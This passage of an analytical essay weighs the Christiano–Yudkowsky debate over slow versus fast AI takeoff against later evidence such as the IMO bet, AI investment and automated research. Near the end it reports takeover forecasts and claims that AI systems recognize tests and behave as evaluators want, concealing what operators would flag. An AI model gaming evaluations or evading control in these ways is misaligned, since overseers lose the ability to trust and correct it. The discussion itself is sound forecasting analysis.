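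Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the unit in hindsight because it made the jump seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the self-taught version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain represented 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. At least two of those 11 years came from better hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gap, so he lowered his estimate to seven to nine years. He settled on about ten and conceded that this was a lot more than five.

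A ten-year lead is the smallest that AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's lead to "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind arrived. Zen, a leading earlier program, was mostly the work of one programmer. In chess, which had drawn far more effort, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018, though neural networks had not yet had their full effect on chess engines. Christiano's theory predicts this contrast, but two games are a small sample, and he acknowledged that he shouldn't get much credit for explaining AlphaGo afterwards.

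His explanation also implies that a large field is protected against jumps only if new money arrives slowly compared with what the field has already spent. In the earlier exchange, he said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research had spent $100 billion in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year (Yudkowsky and Christiano). In the model above, that is the same elevenfold increase in total spending as when a $100 million team enters a $10 million field.

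### The Wright Flyer and the argument from secrets

Yudkowsky's main objection to this argument is that heavy investment in a field can miss the part that matters. In his example of AlphaGo, other companies were already investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a similar system. He sees the Wright Flyer the same way, as a prototype built outside the main spending on travelling machines, and the first pile and the bomb as prototypes built outside the mainstream of military research. In the model above, $100 billion of past spending offers no protection if it went to something else.

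Yudkowsky borrowed a term from the investor Peter Thiel, who calls important facts that people could know but mostly don't "secrets". According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's essay describes a world without any. Nobody in that world could spend $1 billion on the true path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which path it was and be investing in it. He said a world that efficient would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. He also pointed out that financial markets react late to news, even though they have far more participants than the semiconductor industry.

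Yudkowsky thought AGI might come from a line of work that was already well explored and profitable, but he objected to treating this as the default and asked how Christiano could know it in advance.

Christiano thought that secrets of this kind become rarer as the stakes rise. Few people were trying to fly in 1903 because an early aeroplane was worth so little, and others had to improve the Flyer a lot before it was important. The historical record supports him. According to Grace, the Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of a fast liner, and could have crossed only a small fraction of the ocean. The first pile produced almost no power, and the bomb took another two and a half years and most of the Manhattan Project's money. Both prototypes appeared suddenly, but many people were working on the technologies by the time they changed the world.

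The Flyer supports Yudkowsky's forecast only if an AI prototype, unlike the Flyer, can carry out the rest of its own development. This is the claim about foom again, and aviation can't provide evidence for it. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He said he expected AGI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different, and that he would worry much less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

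Nate Soares of MIRI suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky place AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer at different points in the field's history. In his account, Christiano thinks it has already arrived in AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and that AI now faces a long slog towards the equivalent of commercial aircraft. Yudkowsky thinks some large insights are still missing and that progress could be quick once somebody finds them.

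In November 2021, during an argument about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games unusually fast, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-shaking AGI coming from mainstream research and not from a "weird corner". Christiano answered, "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption." He meant that anything close to transforming the world would have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, because investors would have bet on its potential beforehand. He didn't mean that the winning method must already be the most profitable way of doing anything, since methods improve at different rates and one can still suddenly become prominent.

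This makes the argument from history narrower than the three claims suggest. It requires heavy investment to reach the right line of research well before that line becomes dangerous. Enormous spending on AI as a whole does not guarantee this, since much of the money could go to systems that never lead to AGI. Christiano accepted that it would count against his view if important AI applications came from clever ideas in uncrowded areas, and that a single clear case near the threshold could refute it.

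## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

In autumn 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for an event they disagreed about that would happen before the end of the world. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, from benchmark scores to language model revenue. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because he expects a sharp break only near the end and would forecast the years before it by extending trends, much as Christiano does. Their clearest disagreement, over the world-output test, is awkward to bet on for the same reason. They discussed a simpler version, whether world growth would reach 10% in some year before takeoff, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win it until doom.

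Yudkowsky claimed that events such as AlphaGo had surprised people like Christiano. Christiano objected that these events were evidence for Yudkowsky's view only if Yudkowsky had given them a higher probability beforehand. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named a possible test, Christiano told him that present conditions were too unlike those near takeoff for it to count.

Suppose one view assigns an event a 10% chance and another assigns it 20%. If the event happens, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the 20% view. If it doesn't, they shift towards the 10% view by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so about six non-events cancel one event. Even if 20% is exactly right, it would take nearly seventy independent questions like this, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. A view that allows almost anything gains little under this rule because it spreads its probability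 over many outcomes. Yudkowsky accepted this scoring method. He expected that in a jumpy world Christiano would make small gains in most weeks and lose more than that once every year or two.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found one of those rare surprises. EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames each, about two hours of play, whereas DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had trained on 200 million. If true, he said, this was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". But MuZero, with 2,000 times as many frames, had also reached higher scores. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a more data-efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to do equally well. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain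 didn't stand out.

Karnofsky asked why the claim of falsification still stood after the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky replied that he had first thought the gain was ten- to a hundredfold, and agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. Christiano later added that DeepMind had published similar results right after their discussion, and that it seemed to have cared little about this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" to Christiano.

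Both men called this a small point. Yudkowsky thought a tenfold gain could be enough to start a jumpy takeoff, but he worried more about an innovation that turns something impossible into something merely expensive. Such an innovation might look like a 20% improvement on the benchmark its inventors were using, so smooth benchmark curves wouldn't rule it out.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. In late 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for a gold-medal AI, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Under the terms in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest had to win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits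 and other conditions. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as the sixth with some exceptions.

Christiano also said in advance how he would update. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (a factor of two) from a gold medal, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit from a failure. Gold would also raise Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than gradual scaling does. Yet he thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to break. These statements fit together poorly, because going from 30% to 50% more than doubles the odds of a hard takeoff, which is a large update from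 a result that barely tests continuity.

AI reached gold in steps. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems achieved the silver standard, although, as a commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* noted, they took up to three days over some problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet scored gold. Within days of that contest OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores, with five of the six problems solved. Neither solved the sixth, so Christiano's 4% event did not happen. (DeepMind had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but that year his definition picked out the third.)

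It was not obvious whether this met the terms. The Grand Challenge required the AI's code to be public before the contest, a condition that Yudkowsky had dismissed as irrelevant to whether the capability existed. In his clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano attributes the main confusion to the deadline, which could mean the 2025 contest or the end of 2025. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed it.

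Yudkowsky gained one bit under the agreed scoring. The result shows that Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. But he had said beforehand that bronze or silver would not surprise him, and moving from silver to gold in a year is not a large jump. Another commenter admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### The forecasts of 2021 and the record

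The scale of investment in AI would separate the two views more clearly. In September 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research. He predicted that investment would reach trillions before takeoff, mostly in hope of future profit, and that revenues would probably be in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later Yudkowsky said that more than $50 billion for a single AGI project would look slightly more like Christiano's world than his own, and that $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely in Christiano's.

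By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Revenue is far lower. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). Christiano thought investment on this scale much more likely than Yudkowsky did, but the trillions in revenue he described have yet to appear. None of this directly shows whether a threshold exists because, as Yudkowsky argued, heavy spending can still miss the research that matters.

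Christiano's prediction about Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was less accurate. He believed that Nvidia charged about ten times what its chips cost to make, and he expected competitors to erode the markup. Instead, its gross margin rose from about 65% in fiscal 2022 to about 75% in fiscal 2025. A years-long lead in such a lucrative market is evidence against his view of competition, though it too is not evidence for or against a threshold in AI.

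Christiano was right about the direction coding assistants would take. He expected crappy ones, then slightly less crappy ones, until they made programming much faster. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $320 million by 2026. Coding assistants now earn billions. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano therefore deserves some credit for predicting steady improvement, but less than he would if his revenue estimate hadn't been so low.

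One forecast did concern a threshold. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected later models to overcome this before the end. Yudkowsky thought that would take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought it would be enough to add layers and perhaps change the training objective. The leading models whose designs are public are still mostly transformers, like GPT-3, with a great deal of reinforcement learning added. That looks more like Christiano's forecast, and it weakens the idea that general intelligence depended on one missing component. But the two never settled which changes count as big, and Yudkowsky can still argue that the component is missing.

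#### Automated research

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. Christiano expected AI to take over the work gradually, before then. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

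Christiano thought this kind of partial, uneven automation was more likely, and it bears on the threshold more directly than any other evidence in the record. If those percentages were shares of all research work, and the agents did their part instantly, the formula for a subcritical pile would give a 1.3-fold speed-up in March and a 1.9-fold speed-up in October. The true speed-up is probably smaller, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and much of their work takes longer than four hours. The figures show AI's share rising, but they can't show how abruptly the last part of the work will be automated.

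The same results are a different problem for Christiano. In 2021 he listed things he thought would not happen until world output had doubled within a four-year period, or at the earliest until such a doubling was beginning. One was automated researchers able to run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. OpenAI's agents are close to that, if not already there, but world output is still growing at about 3% a year, with no sign of such a doubling. The slow growth by itself hardly separates the two views, because Christiano didn't expect explosive growth so soon. But Yudkowsky expected powerful prototypes that the economy had barely absorbed, so his prediction did better here. This supports his claim that impressive technology can come without a matching effect on the world, which could be true with or without a sharp threshold.

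METR, which evaluates AI models, analyzed OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Ten months at that rate equal nearly six years of progress at the old rate, which puts the loss about five years ahead of trend. If the pace held for roughly another ten months, the loss would be ten years ahead, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

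Christiano said in 2021 that big breaks in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. METR tracked change over time, not with model size, so larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration it found. Yudkowsky did give sharp upward breaks in general a higher probability than Christiano did. But Christiano also predicted that research would speed up as AI did more of it, and METR found a steeper slope, not a jump. The finding would favour Yudkowsky more clearly if the acceleration came from one new method.

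### Where the two men stand now

Christiano now expects powerful AI far sooner than he did in early 2022, when he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. In November 2026 he opened his Hinton Lectures, part of an annual series on AI risk in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

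These are forecasts of danger, and a takeover could follow either a slow or a fast takeoff. His interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, bears more on speed. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. If that happened, there would be no time for a four-year doubling of world output first, so takeoff could pass his 2018 test for slow takeoff only if the wider economy took years to respond.

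In 2021 Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. AI would replace human researchers one for one, and earlier systems would have had no effect on the physical economy, which would change only after software had improved explosively. He called this unlikely but coherent. He later told Patel something close to it, arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He still seems to expect several generations of models before then, with AI doing more of the research in each.

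He also said at the lectures that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is an early, imperfect form of the concealment Yudkowsky described, and people have noticed it, as Christiano would expect. But Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that some early AI would learn to avoid doing what its operators would detect as bad, and that the operators would mostly mistake this for good behaviour.

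Yudkowsky has had less to revise because he said so little about the years before takeoff. In November 2021, he no longer thought it most likely that a small group would overtake the big spenders, and he conceded that takeoff might begin slowly, with humans still pushing it along, before it accelerated on its own. The supplement to his 2025 book with Soares still relies on the nuclear pile analogy.

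### Observations still to come

The most useful measurement is how research speeds up as the human share of the work falls. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how long AI will take to go from doing half the work to doing nearly all of it. Extrapolating in a straight line from OpenAI's two figures gives about 15 months to go from 50% to 100%, which is between the month that would support Yudkowsky's view and the years that would support Christiano's. But this estimate is crude and based on short tasks at one company. Regular reports of the overall speed-up, accounting for delays from experiments and training runs, would be far better evidence than task success rates.

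If Christiano's argument about crowded fields is right, rivals should stay close behind the best laboratory, and a lead of several years would count heavily against it. Observers would need to measure the lead in both calendar time and capability. If a laboratory is three months ahead and its research runs at ten times the old speed, its lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace, even if nobody has made a discontinuous leap.

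Gaps between internal and public models complicate both measurements. Christiano noted in 2021 that a big private project can look like a discontinuity to outsiders while the people inside see steady improvement, though he thought such surprises were becoming rarer. If developers now keep their strongest models to themselves, revenue and world output will understate what AI can do, and a later release will look like a jump. If internal records showed smooth progress, the jump would be a result of withholding the model. If they also showed a jump, without a matching rise in computing power or research effort, Yudkowsky would have the kind of evidence that he and Christiano failed to find in 2021.
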